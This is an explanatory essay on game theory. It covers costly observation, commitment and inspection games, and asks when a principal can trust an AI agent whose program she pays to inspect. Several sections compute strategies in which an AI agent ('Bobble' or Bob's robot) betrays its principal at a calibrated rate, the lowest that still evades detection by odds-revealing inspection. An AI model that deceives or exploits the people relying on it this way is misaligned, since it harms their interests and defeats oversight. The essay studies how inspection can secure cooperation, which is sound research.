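Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, found a class of games in which mixed strategies don't rescue the leader. Their main case is a contest, in which two players spend effort on winning a prize. Two lobbying groups fighting over a law are an example. Each side's chance of winning rises with its own effort and falls with its rival's. Unless the two sides are evenly matched, the one that moves first in plain view does better than it would in a simultaneous contest. If the rival has to pay any fee at all to learn how much effort the leader made, this advantage disappears in every equilibrium, pure or mixed. (The equilibria here are subgame perfect, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium that excludes threats a player would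 not carry out.)

The crucial feature is that the leader's payoff is strictly concave in his effort. Plotted on a graph, it forms a single hill that curves downwards everywhere. The proof uses this property several times:

1. A follower who has looked has one best effort, because her own payoff is a hill of the same kind. A follower who has not looked also has one best effort, because her expected payoff is an average of such hills, and the average has the same shape.
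2. The leader's payoff is a weighted average of what he gets if she looks and what he gets if she doesn't. Both are hills, so the average is too, whatever the probability that she looks.
3. The leader thus has one best effort, and he makes it for certain.
4. The follower can work out what it is without paying, so she never looks.

Morgan and Várdy note that the same argument applies to firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no production costs and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader produces 6, the other produces 3, and the leader earns 18.

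If the follower must pay to see the leader's output, the leader could keep some of this advantage only by being unpredictable, say by producing sometimes 4 and sometimes 6. He would mix the two only if they earned him the same profit. But his profit has a single peak, so if 4 and 6 earned the same, 5 would earn more than either. He would then produce 5 every time, and the follower would know this without looking. Once she stops looking, he can't influence her output by changing his own, so both firms return to producing 4.

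In Bagwell's game, by contrast, the leader has only two actions, S and C. If both give him the same payoff, there is no action between them that he would prefer to mixing. Morgan and Várdy note the irony that the assumptions that make a contest mathematically well behaved are the ones that destroy the leader's advantage. Letting the contestants choose when to move does not change the result.

*The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), by the same two economists, extends the result to standard games in which firms sell distinct products and compete on price, and to some indirect forms of commitment.

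### What gives the follower a reason to look

In each of these cases, the leader loses his advantage because the follower can predict him perfectly. In Morgan and Várdy's second model, a tournament, she can't, because luck affects what each player's effort achieves. The follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort. A long jumper, for example, sees how far her rival jumped but not how hard he tried. Even if she knows exactly how hard he will try, she doesn't know how far he will jump, and the distance affects how much effort she should make. If the fee is low enough, she looks every time, and the leader keeps the full value of moving first without having to randomise.

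Private information can have a similar effect. A firm may know that its rival produces more when the rival's costs are low, but not know what those costs are. The firm can then learn something by observing the rival's output, even though the rival does not randomize. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that Maggi (1999) used private information to restore the leader's advantage in games with noisy observation, and they expect the same method to work when observation is costly.

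Imperfect rationality can also restore the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports this result for smooth games in a quantal-response equilibrium, where players usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes, more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. This plausibly happens for two reasons. The leader becomes harder to predict, so the follower has more to learn by looking. And if the fee is tiny, a follower who looks without good reason loses very little, so she will look fairly often anyway.

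Another proposal, in Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy, whereas Morgan and Várdy offer her only a perfect look or none. The cost rises without limit as the signal approaches perfection. At a precision of 60 per cent, for example, she sees the leader's real effort with probability 0.6 and otherwise gets a random signal that she can't distinguish from a real one. Pelosse argues that a leader who is the favourite can then randomise between the effort he would make in plain view and a slightly higher one. The follower can't be sure that she faces the lower effort, so she reduces her own, and the leader earns more than he would by committing openly.

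But the proof relies on an unusual assumption about the noise. The random signals follow the same probabilities as the leader's mixture if he mixes, but some other distribution if he chooses a single effort. Normally a mixed strategy can't do better than the best action in it, because its payoff is an average of theirs. In this model it can, because the decision to mix changes the signals the follower gets. Pelosse's result therefore leaves open whether finer signals alone would restore the leader's advantage.

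Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that the negative results are fragile. People are rarely certain about someone else's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so a follower will almost always have some reason to look. This is a fair criticism of models in which even a one-cent fee destroys the value of commitment. But slight doubt justifies paying only a small fee, and real inspections can be expensive.

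### How the trust game fits in

Alice's game supports both halves of Várdy's analysis. Bobble gets nothing in the pure equilibria, but in the inspection equilibrium it gets R, the full $25,000 it could have earned by visibly committing to cooperate. The economists' negative result rules out cooperation in pure equilibria, so it is compatible with the theorem of Kovařík and colleagues, which shows cooperation in a mixed equilibrium.

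Morgan and Várdy's result for smooth games does not apply, because Bobble can only be honest or steal. It has no action in between, whereas a firm can produce 5 units instead of 4 or 6. A program that cooperates half the time doesn't give Bobble a middle action, because an action-revealing inspection shows Alice how the random draw came out. The program therefore earns Bobble only the average of what honesty and theft would earn it.

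The tournament suggests how Alice and Bobble could manage without deliberate randomising. Suppose that one AI in ten betrays its client because of a fault, whatever Bobble has instructed it to do. If Bobble always instructs cooperation, blind trust is worth 22.5 − 10 = 12.5 to Alice, in thousands of dollars, and inspection is worth 22.5 − 7 = 15.5. She therefore inspects every time. Bobble would then earn nothing by instructing betrayal, so it has good reason to remain honest. The faults make inspection worth its price, as Bobble's occasional dishonesty did before.

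A fault rate of 1 per cent would not be enough, because an inspection would then be worth only $1,000 to Alice. She would rather trust blindly than pay $7,000 to inspect, and Bobble would again be tempted to steal. To keep her willing to inspect, the total rate of betrayal would still have to be 7 per cent, so Bobble's own dishonesty would have to account for the other six percentage points.

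## What if inspection reveals only the odds of betrayal?

In the simple trust game, cooperation disappears again if Alice can see only how likely a program is to betray her, however cheap inspection is. The other side can submit a program that betrays her just rarely enough for her to trust it. Trusting it earns her nothing on average, so she never recovers the inspection fee and stops inspecting. Cooperation can return in richer games, for example if Alice also has a safer but less profitable way to trust and the program can't tell which way she has chosen.

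### Where the random draw happens

Kovařík and colleagues explain the two kinds of inspection with a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which Bob sends a robot to play against Alice. Uniform-bot uses its own random number generator to pick rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. Alice can predict its pick with an action-revealing inspection, so she wins every time. If the inspection is odds-revealing, she learns only that each move has a probability of one third, which doesn't help her.

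Bob could also make the draw himself and send Rock-bot, Paper-bot or Scissors-bot, each of which always plays the same move. Without an inspection, Alice couldn't tell the difference, but either kind of inspection would now show her the exact move, because Bob makes the draw before she looks.

The two kinds of inspection therefore differ only if the robot still has a random draw to make that Alice can't predict. She can predict the draw if the robot computes its "random" numbers from a starting value she knows, because she can run the same computation, but not if the numbers come from a physical process such as quantum noise. Kovařík and colleagues consider odds-revealing inspection the more realistic model for this reason.

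Under action-revealing inspection, only the overall probability of each action matters to Bob, so either he or the robot can randomize. Under odds-revealing inspection, it matters which of them randomizes, so his strategy has two layers. He picks a robot, perhaps at random, and the robot then picks an action, perhaps at random.

Suppose Bob sends Rock-bot 70 per cent of the time and Uniform-bot otherwise, so that Alice faces rock 80 per cent of the time. She should play paper if she doesn't inspect, and also if an odds-revealing inspection shows her Rock-bot. If it shows her Uniform-bot, every move is equally good, so she may as well play paper again. Alice learns which bot Bob sent, but she would do just as well without inspecting.

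In general, inspection that reveals only the odds of betrayal is worth nothing to Alice if one action is a best reply to every robot Bob might send. This follows from the definition of the value of information, with robots in place of actions.

### Why Bob's robot stops being fully honest

In the follow-up paper's game, Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot, here sent by Bob. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it betrays her, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Inspection costs $2,000. If it is action-revealing, Alice earns $17,600 and Bob earns $20,000 on average in the inspection equilibrium.

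Now suppose that inspection reveals only the odds. If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth

20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100

to Alice, and her trust is worth 100 − 80q to Bob. Bob can reason as follows:

1. If he sends a robot that always cooperates, Alice will trust it after inspecting it, and he will earn 20.
2. If he sends one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, trusting it is still worth 18.8 to her. She will trust it too, and he will earn 20.8.
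3. He can continue down to 85 per cent, where trusting the robot is worth exactly 2 to Alice and just covers her fee.
4. He can go lower still. By the time Alice decides whether to trust the robot, she has already paid the fee and can't get it back, so she will trust any robot that is better than walking out. The limit is a cooperation rate of 5/6, or 83.3 per cent, where trusting it is worth nothing to her and 33.3 to Bob.

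A robot that cooperates 83.3 per cent of the time earns Bob more than one that cooperates more often, whether Alice inspects or trusts blindly. If she walks out without inspecting, all robots earn him the same. So if there is any chance that Alice will inspect or trust blindly, Bob will never send a robot that cooperates more than 83.3 per cent of the time.

But walking out is a best reply to every robot that cooperates 83.3 per cent of the time or less. Inspection therefore gains Alice nothing and costs her 2, so she stops inspecting. This leaves the original game, in which she always walks out. The argument works for any positive fee.

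Bobble could do the same in the standard example, where the limit is 80 per cent. An AI that cooperated at this rate would earn Bobble 50 on average whenever Alice trusted it, which is all the wealth the deal creates. Alice would lose the full $7,000 on average whenever she paid for an inspection.

This trick doesn't work when inspection reveals the robot's action. If Alice inspected the 83.3 per cent robot, she would refuse it one time in six, so it would earn Bob only 16.7, compared with 20 for an honest robot.

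The argument assumes that Alice trusts the robot when she is indifferent. If she walked out instead, Bob could send a robot that cooperates 84 per cent of the time. Trusting it would be worth 0.8 to her, which is enough for her to trust it but not enough to cover her inspection fee.

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that adding odds-revealing inspection to any game preserves all of its original equilibria, whatever the price of inspection. These include the walk-out equilibria that action-revealing inspection would eliminate. Bob can send a single robot programmed with his probabilities from the original equilibrium. In equilibrium, Alice already knows which robot he will send, so she would learn nothing by inspecting it.

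### Committing to odds

Bob's 83.3 per cent robot cooperates with the probability he would choose if he could openly commit to one. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) studies two-player games in which a leader commits to probabilities and the other player gives her best reply. It finds that the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, or in any correlated equilibrium, where a shared random signal helps the players coordinate. The result no longer holds with three or more players.

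The leader's gain can come at the follower's expense. If Bob could commit only to an action, he would choose cooperation, and he and Alice would each get 20. If he could commit to odds, he would cooperate with 83.3 per cent probability and get 33.3 on average, while Alice would average zero, which is just enough to stop her from walking out.

An open commitment of this kind would still work, because Alice would see it for free and lose nothing by trusting Bob. If she has to pay to see it, she needs some profit from the deal to cover the fee. Bob would be willing to leave her that profit if it persuaded her to inspect, since even an 85 per cent robot would earn him 32. But Alice can't see which robot he has sent until she has paid, and if he expects her to pay, he does better to send the 83.3 per cent robot. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side must spend money first and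 the other can then take the profit that would have justified spending it.

Being able to randomize hurts Bob too. If his robots had no source of randomness, each would have to be fully honest or fully dishonest. Inspection would then reveal what the robot will do, and Bob could earn 20 in the inspection equilibrium instead of nothing.

This is also why the positive theorem for generalised trust games doesn't carry over. Kovařík and colleagues' definition of these games guarantees that both players gain when the agent commits to a single action, but not that the principal gains when the agent commits only to the odds of each action.

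### When the agent sees the principal's move

Odds-revealing inspection also fails in games other than the simple trust game. Theorem 5.1 in the follow-up paper covers any finite two-player game in which the principal moves first and the agent sees her move before responding. The agent must not choose a response if another would be better for both players, but it doesn't have to choose its own best response. In every such game, adding odds-revealing inspection creates no Pareto-improving equilibrium, meaning one that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game.

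The proof depends on the principal's guaranteed payoff, which is the most she can be sure of getting whatever the agent does. In the trust game it is zero, because she can always walk out. An agent that sees her move can respond to each possible move differently, and Bob can exploit this when he designs his robot:

1. He picks the move that he would like Alice to make, such as trusting the robot.
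2. He programs the robot to respond to every other move in the way that suits him best. The condition on responses implies that whatever is better for him is worse for her, so these responses are also the harshest possible. None of the other moves then gives her more than her guaranteed payoff.
3. He programs the robot to respond to the move he wants with odds that give her exactly her guaranteed payoff. She has no better move, so she is willing to make this one.

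If Alice inspects the robot, she gets her guaranteed payoff minus the fee. She could get that payoff without inspecting, so she never pays the fee. The simple trust game is a special case because it is equivalent to a game in which the robot sees her move.

### A safer way to trust

Alice does better if she has a second way to trust the robot and it can't tell which one she has chosen. In the example of Kovařík and colleagues, she can secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks. This partial trust halves the profit but makes it much harder for the robot to steal from her:

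| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, the extra option changes nothing. Bob does better by betraying Alice whenever there is a chance she trusts him, fully or partially, so she always walks out.

Suppose now that she can pay 2 to see the odds. If the robot cooperates with probability q, full trust is worth 120q − 100 to her and partial trust is worth 35q − 25. Full trust is her best reply if q is at least 15/17, or 88.2 per cent. Partial trust is best between 5/7 (71.4 per cent) and 15/17, and walking out is best below that. (Kovařík and colleagues print 88.3 per cent here, and 83.5 per cent for the limit in the simple game. The exact fractions are 15/17 and 5/6.)

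Bob could send any of infinitely many robots, but only the least honest robot in each of these ranges matters, because he gains nothing by being more honest than Alice's reply requires. That leaves three:

| How often the robot cooperates | Alice's reply if she inspects | Bob's payoff if she inspects | Bob's payoff if she trusts partially without inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15/17 of the time | Full trust | 29.4 | 11.8 |
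| 5/7 of the time | Partial trust | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Never | Walking out | 0 | 25 |

Inspection now gives Bob a reason to be fairly honest. If he sends a robot that cooperates 15/17 of the time and Alice inspects it, she will trust it fully instead of partially, and his payoff will rise from 11.8 to 29.4. If the robot cooperated slightly less often, she would not trust it fully.

In equilibrium, Bob sends either this robot or one that always betrays, while Alice either inspects or trusts partially without inspecting. The indifference principle again gives the probabilities of each choice.

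Full and partial trust are each worth 5.9 to Alice against the 15/17 robot, so inspecting it doesn't help her. Inspecting the robot that always betrays saves her the 25 she would lose by trusting it partially. She is willing to mix if the average saving equals the fee. This requires Bob to send the robot that always betrays 2/25 of the time, or 8 per cent, and the 15/17 robot the other 92 per cent.

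Let s be the probability that Alice inspects. Bob is indifferent between his two robots if

29.4s + 11.8(1 − s) = 25(1 − s)

which gives s = 9/29, or about 31 per cent. Both robots then earn him 17.2, while the 5/7 robot would earn him only 14.3. Alice earns 0.92 × 5.9 − 2, or about 3.4. If she trusted fully without inspecting, she would lose 2.6 on average, and if she walked out, she would get nothing. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, and both are better off than without inspection.

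Cooperation is much less complete in this equilibrium than with action-revealing inspection. Across both robots, Bob's side betrays Alice about 19 per cent of the time when she trusts without inspecting. A robot that passes inspection may also betray her. Alice trusts fully only after inspecting, so she loses the whole $100,000 only to robots she has paid to inspect, which happens in about one game in 30.

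The next table compares the two games under different assumptions, with Alice's payoff first. The last two rows use an inspection price of 2 and show the inspection equilibrium where there is one.

| | Simple trust game | With partial trust |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment or inspection | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bob openly commits to an action | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Bob openly commits to odds | 0, 33.3 | 5.9, 29.4 |
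| Action-revealing inspection | 17.6, 20 | 17.6, 20 |
| Odds-revealing inspection | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 |

Partial trust helps Alice because it gives her a better alternative to full trust. Bob has to offer her as much as she would get by trusting his robot partially, which is 5.9, whereas in the simple game he only has to match the zero she would get by walking out. His offer now leaves her enough to pay for occasional inspections. If an inspection cost more than about 4.8, it would not, and the equilibrium would disappear.

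With action-revealing inspection, Bob earns as much as he would by openly committing to an action. With odds-revealing inspection, he earns much less than he would by openly committing to odds, 17.2 instead of 29.4. The shortfall comes from the games in which Alice doesn't look, because she then trusts him only partially. (Action-revealing inspection isn't always better for the players, however. It could also reveal a randomly chosen password that Bob needs to keep secret.)

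The robot must not know how far Alice trusts it. If it did, Theorem 5.1 would apply. Bob could program it to betray her whenever she trusted it partially and to cooperate 83.3 per cent of the time when she trusted it fully. She would then lose 25 by trusting it partially and gain nothing on average by trusting it fully, so she would again have no reason to inspect.

### How general the partial-trust result is

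Whether odds-revealing inspection helps is NP-hard to decide for games in general, so Kovařík and colleagues look for classes of games in which the answer is predictable. One such class is what they call generalised partial-trust games, which can have any finite number of trust levels. These games have the following features:

- The agent can only cooperate or betray.
- The principal can walk out, which gives both players zero.
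- At every level of trust, both players profit if the agent cooperates. If it betrays, it gets even more and the principal makes a loss.
- A higher level of trust increases both players' profits from cooperation, the principal's loss from betrayal and the agent's gain from it.

There is also a technical condition on ties. If the principal is indifferent between a level of trust and a lottery between two other actions, whatever the agent does, then the agent must be indifferent between them too.

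Under Theorem 5.4, odds-revealing inspection introduces a Pareto-improving equilibrium in such a game if the price is low enough and two further conditions hold. The first condition is that some level of partial trust gives the principal a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. In the example, the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust.

A smaller loan on the same terms would not meet this condition. If Alice lent the robot $50,000 instead of $100,000, she would stand to gain 10 or lose 50, the same ratio as before. On average, this would be no better for her than tossing a coin to decide whether to lend the full amount or nothing. Bob could still send the 83.3 per cent robot, and her average profit would then be zero with either loan. Partial trust helps only if it reduces her possible loss by a larger proportion than her possible profit.

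The second condition is that the agent's payoff from cooperating under full trust must be high enough compared with the other payoffs. Otherwise, the agent might settle for partial trust. Suppose Bob earned only 14 under full trust if his robot cooperated and 30 if it betrayed Alice. The equilibrium described above would then give him 13.6, but the 5/7 robot would earn him 14.3 whether Alice inspected it or not. He would switch to that robot, so the equilibrium would no longer hold.

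When both conditions hold, the new equilibrium has the same form as in the example. The agent usually cooperates with a probability just high enough to earn full trust from a principal who inspects, but sometimes betrays for certain. The principal sometimes inspects, and otherwise chooses the second-highest of the trust levels that are ever worth choosing.

### Trust combined with coordination

Alice may need to know what Bob plans to do as well as whether he is honest. If the players only need to choose the same option, inspection that reveals only the odds can prevent the worst mix-ups, but its equilibria are never better for both players than settling on the best option. Inspection is more useful when the players face a trust problem as well as a coordination problem.

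An example from Kovařík and colleagues has two possible joint projects, which could be a farm and a shop. Alice and Bob each choose a project or opt out, without seeing the other's choice. A player who opts out gets 1. If they choose different projects, or if only one of them opts out, whoever chose a project gets nothing. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game there:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob betrays |
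|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −99, 40 |
| Alice walks out of the farm | 10, −99 | 10, −99 |
| Alice walks out of the shop | 9, −99 | 9, −99 |

Without inspection, Bob would betray Alice in either project if she trusted him, so she would walk out and leave him with a loss of 99. He therefore opts out at the start, as does she, and each gets a payoff of 1.

In the farm, Bob has to offer Alice at least 10 to win her trust, because she would get that by walking out. His robot must therefore cooperate 91.6 per cent of the time (109/119), which earns him 21.7. In the shop he has to offer her only 9, so the robot can cooperate 90.8 per cent of the time and earn him 21.8. Alice therefore prefers the farm and Bob prefers the shop.

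At an inspection price of 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends the farm robot seven times in nine and the shop robot twice in nine. Alice either inspects or trusts him and goes straight to the farm. Inspection is worth paying for because no single action is a best reply to both robots. If she goes to the farm when Bob's robot is in the shop, she gets nothing instead of 9. That would happen two times in nine, so inspecting first gains her 2 on average, which equals the fee.

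Bob earns 21.7 from the farm robot whether Alice inspects or not. The shop robot earns him 21.8 if she inspects and nothing if she doesn't. To make him indifferent between the two robots, she must inspect 129 times in 130. (The paper's appendix gives 129/259, but its conclusion still holds.) On average, Alice earns 7.8 and Bob earns 21.7, compared with 1 each if they opted out.

Theorem 5.9 extends this result to games with any number of such projects. Odds-revealing inspection introduces a Pareto-improving equilibrium if the price is low enough and two conditions hold:

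- If Bob could commit to odds in each project, no project that was best for him would also be best for Alice. This disagreement gives him a reason to vary his choice, and so gives her a reason to inspect.
- Bob's payoff if Alice joins him in a project and then walks out is low enough. Otherwise, he might send a robot that always betrays her in her favourite project and hope that she doesn't inspect it.

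Bob can also have a reason to vary his choice if two projects are equally good for him. One such example, which allows complete honesty, has two identical projects in which Alice gets 1 whether she trusts an honest robot or walks out on it. If there is any chance that the robot will betray her, walking out is strictly better for her, and Bob makes a loss if she walks out on a robot that would have cooperated. He therefore has reason to make his robot completely honest. He chooses each project half the time, Alice inspects every time to find out which one he chose, and the robot never betrays her. Bob earns 1, and Alice earns 1 minus the fee.

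Kovařík and colleagues point out that the equilibrium with the farm and the shop, unlike the one with partial trust, isn't evolutionarily stable, so small departures from it can grow. If Bob sends the shop robot slightly too often, Alice does best to inspect every time. Bob then does best to send the shop robot every time. Once he does, Alice knows where to find him and has no reason to inspect, so he is free to betray her, and both end up opting out.

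## Who gains and who loses as inspection gets cheaper?

In Alice's game, a lower price benefits only Alice. She inspects as often as before, while Bobble betrays her less often and earns the same. In other games, cheap inspection can help the principal at the agent's expense, help the agent at the principal's expense, or leave both worse off. (Inspection in this section reveals the agent's action unless stated otherwise.)

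### What changes when the price falls

If the programmer's fee falls from $7,000 to $1,000, Alice still inspects five times in six in the inspection equilibrium, but Bobble betrays her 1 per cent of the time instead of 7 per cent. Alice's average payoff rises from 16.25 to 23.75, while Bobble still gets 25.

The next table shows how this equilibrium responds when one number in the standard example changes and the others stay the same.

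| Change | Alice inspects | Bobble betrays | Alice gets | Bobble gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/6 of the time | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| The price is 1 instead of 7 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| Bobble could steal 300 instead of 150 | 11/12 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| Honesty earns Bobble 50 instead of 25 | 2/3 | 7% | 16.25 | 50 |
| Betrayal would cost Alice 200 instead of 100 | 5/6 | 3.5% | 17.1 | 25 |

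In every row, a change in one player's payoffs changes only the other player's behaviour. This follows from the indifference principle, since each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent between their options.

A bigger prize doesn't make Bobble steal more often. If Bobble could steal $300,000 and Alice still inspected only five times in six, it would betray her every time. She would then stop trusting it without inspecting, and it would no longer gain from betrayal. The players return to equilibrium only when Alice inspects more often and Bobble betrays her as rarely as before. For the same reason, a higher reward for honesty makes Alice inspect less often but doesn't make Bobble more honest.

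Each $1,000 off the price of inspection is worth $1,250 to Alice. Her average payoff is the same as if she inspected every time, so she saves the full $1,000. Bobble also betrays her one percentage point less often, which adds $250 (1 per cent of $25,000).

Alice buys inspections equally often at any price below $20,000. A programmer without competitors could therefore charge $19,000, and in this equilibrium she would still hire him five times in six. The deal would be worth only $1,250 to her on average.

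If a clearer program cut the price of inspection from $21,000 to $19,000, Bobble could go from earning nothing to earning $25,000. Once the price is below $20,000, Bobble has little reason to make its code easier to read, because any further cut would benefit only Alice.

### The classic inspection game

Economists and political scientists have long known the same pattern from models of law enforcement. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the standard version. A citizen gains g from a crime but pays a penalty p if an inspector catches him. An inspection costs the inspector k and earns her a reward r if it uncovers a crime. The penalty is larger than the gain, and the reward is larger than the cost. With the inspector's payoff first:

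| | Citizen obeys the law | Citizen commits the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −k, 0 | r − k, g − p |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | 0, g |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the citizen always obeys the law, the inspector stays at home, and then crime pays. If he always commits the crime, she always inspects, and then it doesn't. The only equilibrium is mixed, and the indifference principle gives its two formulas:

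- The inspector is indifferent when the crime rate times r equals k, so the crime rate is k/r.
- The citizen is indifferent when the inspection rate times p equals g, so the inspection rate is g/p.

Suppose a passenger saves $5 by not buying a train ticket but is fined $100 if caught. Checking a passenger costs the inspector $4, and catching a fare dodger earns the inspector $40. Passengers then travel without a ticket 10 per cent of the time, and inspectors check 5 per cent of passengers. If the fine doubles to $200, inspectors check only 2.5 per cent, and fare dodging stays at 10 per cent. If the cost of a check halves instead, fare dodging falls to 5 per cent, and inspectors still check 5 per cent of passengers.

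The first of these results is that penalties don't affect the crime rate, which Ishikawa and Fontanari call the central paradox of law enforcement. They credit Tsebelis with using the game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent as a force of nature. A driver who considers only how likely the police are to catch him speeding commits this fallacy, because the police adjust to how many people speed. The result about penalties depends on the equilibrium assumption. It fails if the inspector can announce an inspection rate and stick to it, and Ishikawa and Fontanari find that heavy penalties can suppress crime in finite populations that learn by imitation.

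If Alice could not walk out without inspecting, her game with Bobble would have the same structure as this one. A successful theft earns Bobble 125 more than honesty, and being caught leaves it 150 worse off than getting away with the theft, so g is 125 and p is 150. Compared with blind trust, an inspection costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 if Bobble is dishonest, so k is 7 and r is 100. The two formulas then give a 7 per cent chance that Bobble betrays her and a 5/6 chance that she inspects. Her option to walk out without inspecting adds the second kind of equilibrium and the price ceiling.

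Cheaper inspection benefits different people in the two games. In the law-enforcement game, both players have an average payoff of zero in equilibrium whatever an inspection costs, so only the victims, who are not players, benefit from the reduced crime. In the trust game, Alice is both the inspector and the potential victim, so she gets the benefit herself.

### How equilibria move with the price

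Kovařík and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds in every finite two-player game with action-revealing inspection. The set of equilibria can change abruptly only at a finite number of prices, which they call breakpoints. Between neighbouring breakpoints, the principal's strategy in each equilibrium stays constant, while each of the agent's probabilities changes linearly with the price (Proposition 11).

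The reason is the same as in Alice's game. The agent's payoffs don't include the fee, so the same mixture by the principal keeps it indifferent when the price changes between breakpoints. The principal's payoff from inspecting falls by one dollar for each dollar added to the price, so the agent's probabilities must shift in proportion to keep her indifferent. The agent's payoff is therefore constant between breakpoints. If the agent could set the price, it would care only about which interval the price fell in.

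Alice's game has breakpoints at zero and $20,000. The table omits the walk-out equilibria that exist alongside the inspection equilibrium from zero to $20,000.

| Price | Alice inspects | Bobble betrays | Alice gets | Bobble gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (a subsidy) | Always | Never | 26 | 25 |
| 0 | At least 5/6 of the time | Never | 25 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 19 | 5/6 | 19% | 1.25 | 25 |
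| Above 20 | Never | At least 20% | 0 | 0 |

If someone pays Alice to inspect, inspecting is her best choice whatever Bobble does. Bobble then knows she will see its choice, as in a Stackelberg game, so it chooses the action that is best to commit to. Kovařík and colleagues show that the same happens in any game with a subsidy for inspection, however small (Proposition 7).

When inspection is free, the good outcome no longer requires Alice to inspect every time, and one bad equilibrium remains. If Bobble is certain to betray her, Alice does equally well by walking out or inspecting, so she may as well walk out. But if there were even a tiny chance that Bobble would send an honest AI by mistake, she would do better to inspect. Game theorists call an equilibrium trembling-hand perfect if it withstands small mistakes of this kind. With free inspection, Alice inspects every time in every such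 equilibrium of her game.

A subsidy would therefore solve the trust problem completely, but it may be hard to arrange. In the follow-up paper, Kovařík and colleagues doubt that the agent could bring the price down to zero or below, even by paying for the inspection, because the principal would be tempted to inspect less thoroughly and keep some of the money.

Other games can have many more breakpoints. In one example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice and Bob want to meet in Paris but have not agreed on a café, and both get nothing if they go to different ones. Suppose there are three cafés, where a meeting is worth 1, 2 and 3 to Alice. Without inspection, they can settle on any one café, or randomise over any two or all three.

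If Bob randomises between the cafés worth 1 and 2, he must go to the one worth 1 twice as often to keep Alice indifferent. She then gets 2/3 on average wherever she goes. If she knew where to find him, she would average 4/3. The information is worth 2/3 to her, so this equilibrium exists only if an inspection costs at least 0.67. The minimum cost is 0.75 for the cafés worth 1 and 3, 1.2 for those worth 2 and 3, and 1.09 for all three. As the price of inspection rises past these thresholds, the old mixed equilibria return one at a time. With 20 cafés, there can be more than a million thresholds.

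### When only the principal gains

Suppose Bob picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and Alice tries to guess it. He pays her $1 if she is right, and otherwise she pays him $1. Without inspection, Bob picks at random, so Alice wins one time in ten and loses 80 cents on average.

If Bob's opponent can pay 50 cents to find out his number, she does so every time. She always wins and earns 50 cents after the fee, while Bob goes from winning 80 cents on average to losing $1. She would pay up to $1.80 to inspect, and Bob can't discourage her because every number he could pick is equally bad for him once she knows it. In the trust game, by contrast, he can make inspection less valuable by being honest.

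Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the option to inspect never hurts the principal or helps the agent, whatever inspection costs (Proposition 22). The principal can always ignore the option and play as she would without it. The agent can't benefit from an opponent who knows more, because their interests are directly opposed.

An odds-revealing inspection would not help Alice guess the number, just as it didn't help her against Uniform-bot in rock-paper-scissors.

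### When the principal's own option hurts her

In the commitment game of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice may be better off if she can't inspect Bob. With her payoff first:

| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob gets one more from Left than from Right whatever Alice does. So without inspection, he plays Left, she plays Down, and they get 2 and 1.

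If Bob knows that Alice will inspect him, he has to consider how she will respond. If he plays Left, she will play Down and he will get 1. If he plays Right, she will play Up and he will get 2. He therefore plays Right, and Alice gets 1 instead of 2. Being able to see his choice hurts her in this game because it lets him commit to Right.

A subsidy makes this outcome unavoidable. If someone pays Alice 0.5 for each inspection, she will inspect no matter what she expects Bob to do, and he knows it. She ends up with 1.5, less than the 2 she had when she couldn't inspect. She might like to promise Bob that she won't inspect, but he has no way to check, and she would inspect anyway to collect the subsidy.

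At a positive price, the harm depends on which equilibrium the players reach. The original one survives, because an Alice who expects Left has no reason to pay for confirmation. But at a price of 0.2, for example, there are two more:

- Bob plays Right 90 per cent of the time, and Alice inspects half the time and otherwise plays Up. She gets 0.9 and he gets 2.
- Bob plays Left 80 per cent of the time, and Alice inspects half the time and otherwise plays Down. She gets 1.6 and he gets 1.

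Alice does worse in both cases than she would without the option to inspect. A free option can therefore hurt the person who has it, but only because someone else changes his behaviour in anticipation.

In some games, whether a subsidy for inspection helps the inspector depends on what the players would have done without it. Suppose that Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together, but she prefers the opera and he prefers football. Each gets 2 at their favourite event and 1 at the other if they go together, and nothing if they go separately. If someone pays Alice a token amount to inspect Bob, he will choose football, and she will join him and get 1. She is worse off if they would otherwise have gone to the opera, but better off if they would otherwise have chosen at random, because they would often have missed each other and she would have averaged only 2/3.

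### When both players lose

Inspection can also reveal things that the agent needs to keep secret. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice proposes a joint business to Bob. If he accepts, each of them makes 100, and he puts his share into an account protected by a password of four letters. Alice can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. If she guesses correctly, she ends up with 200 and Bob with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, which gives her −999 and gives Bob 123. (He gets some satisfaction from seeing her punished.)

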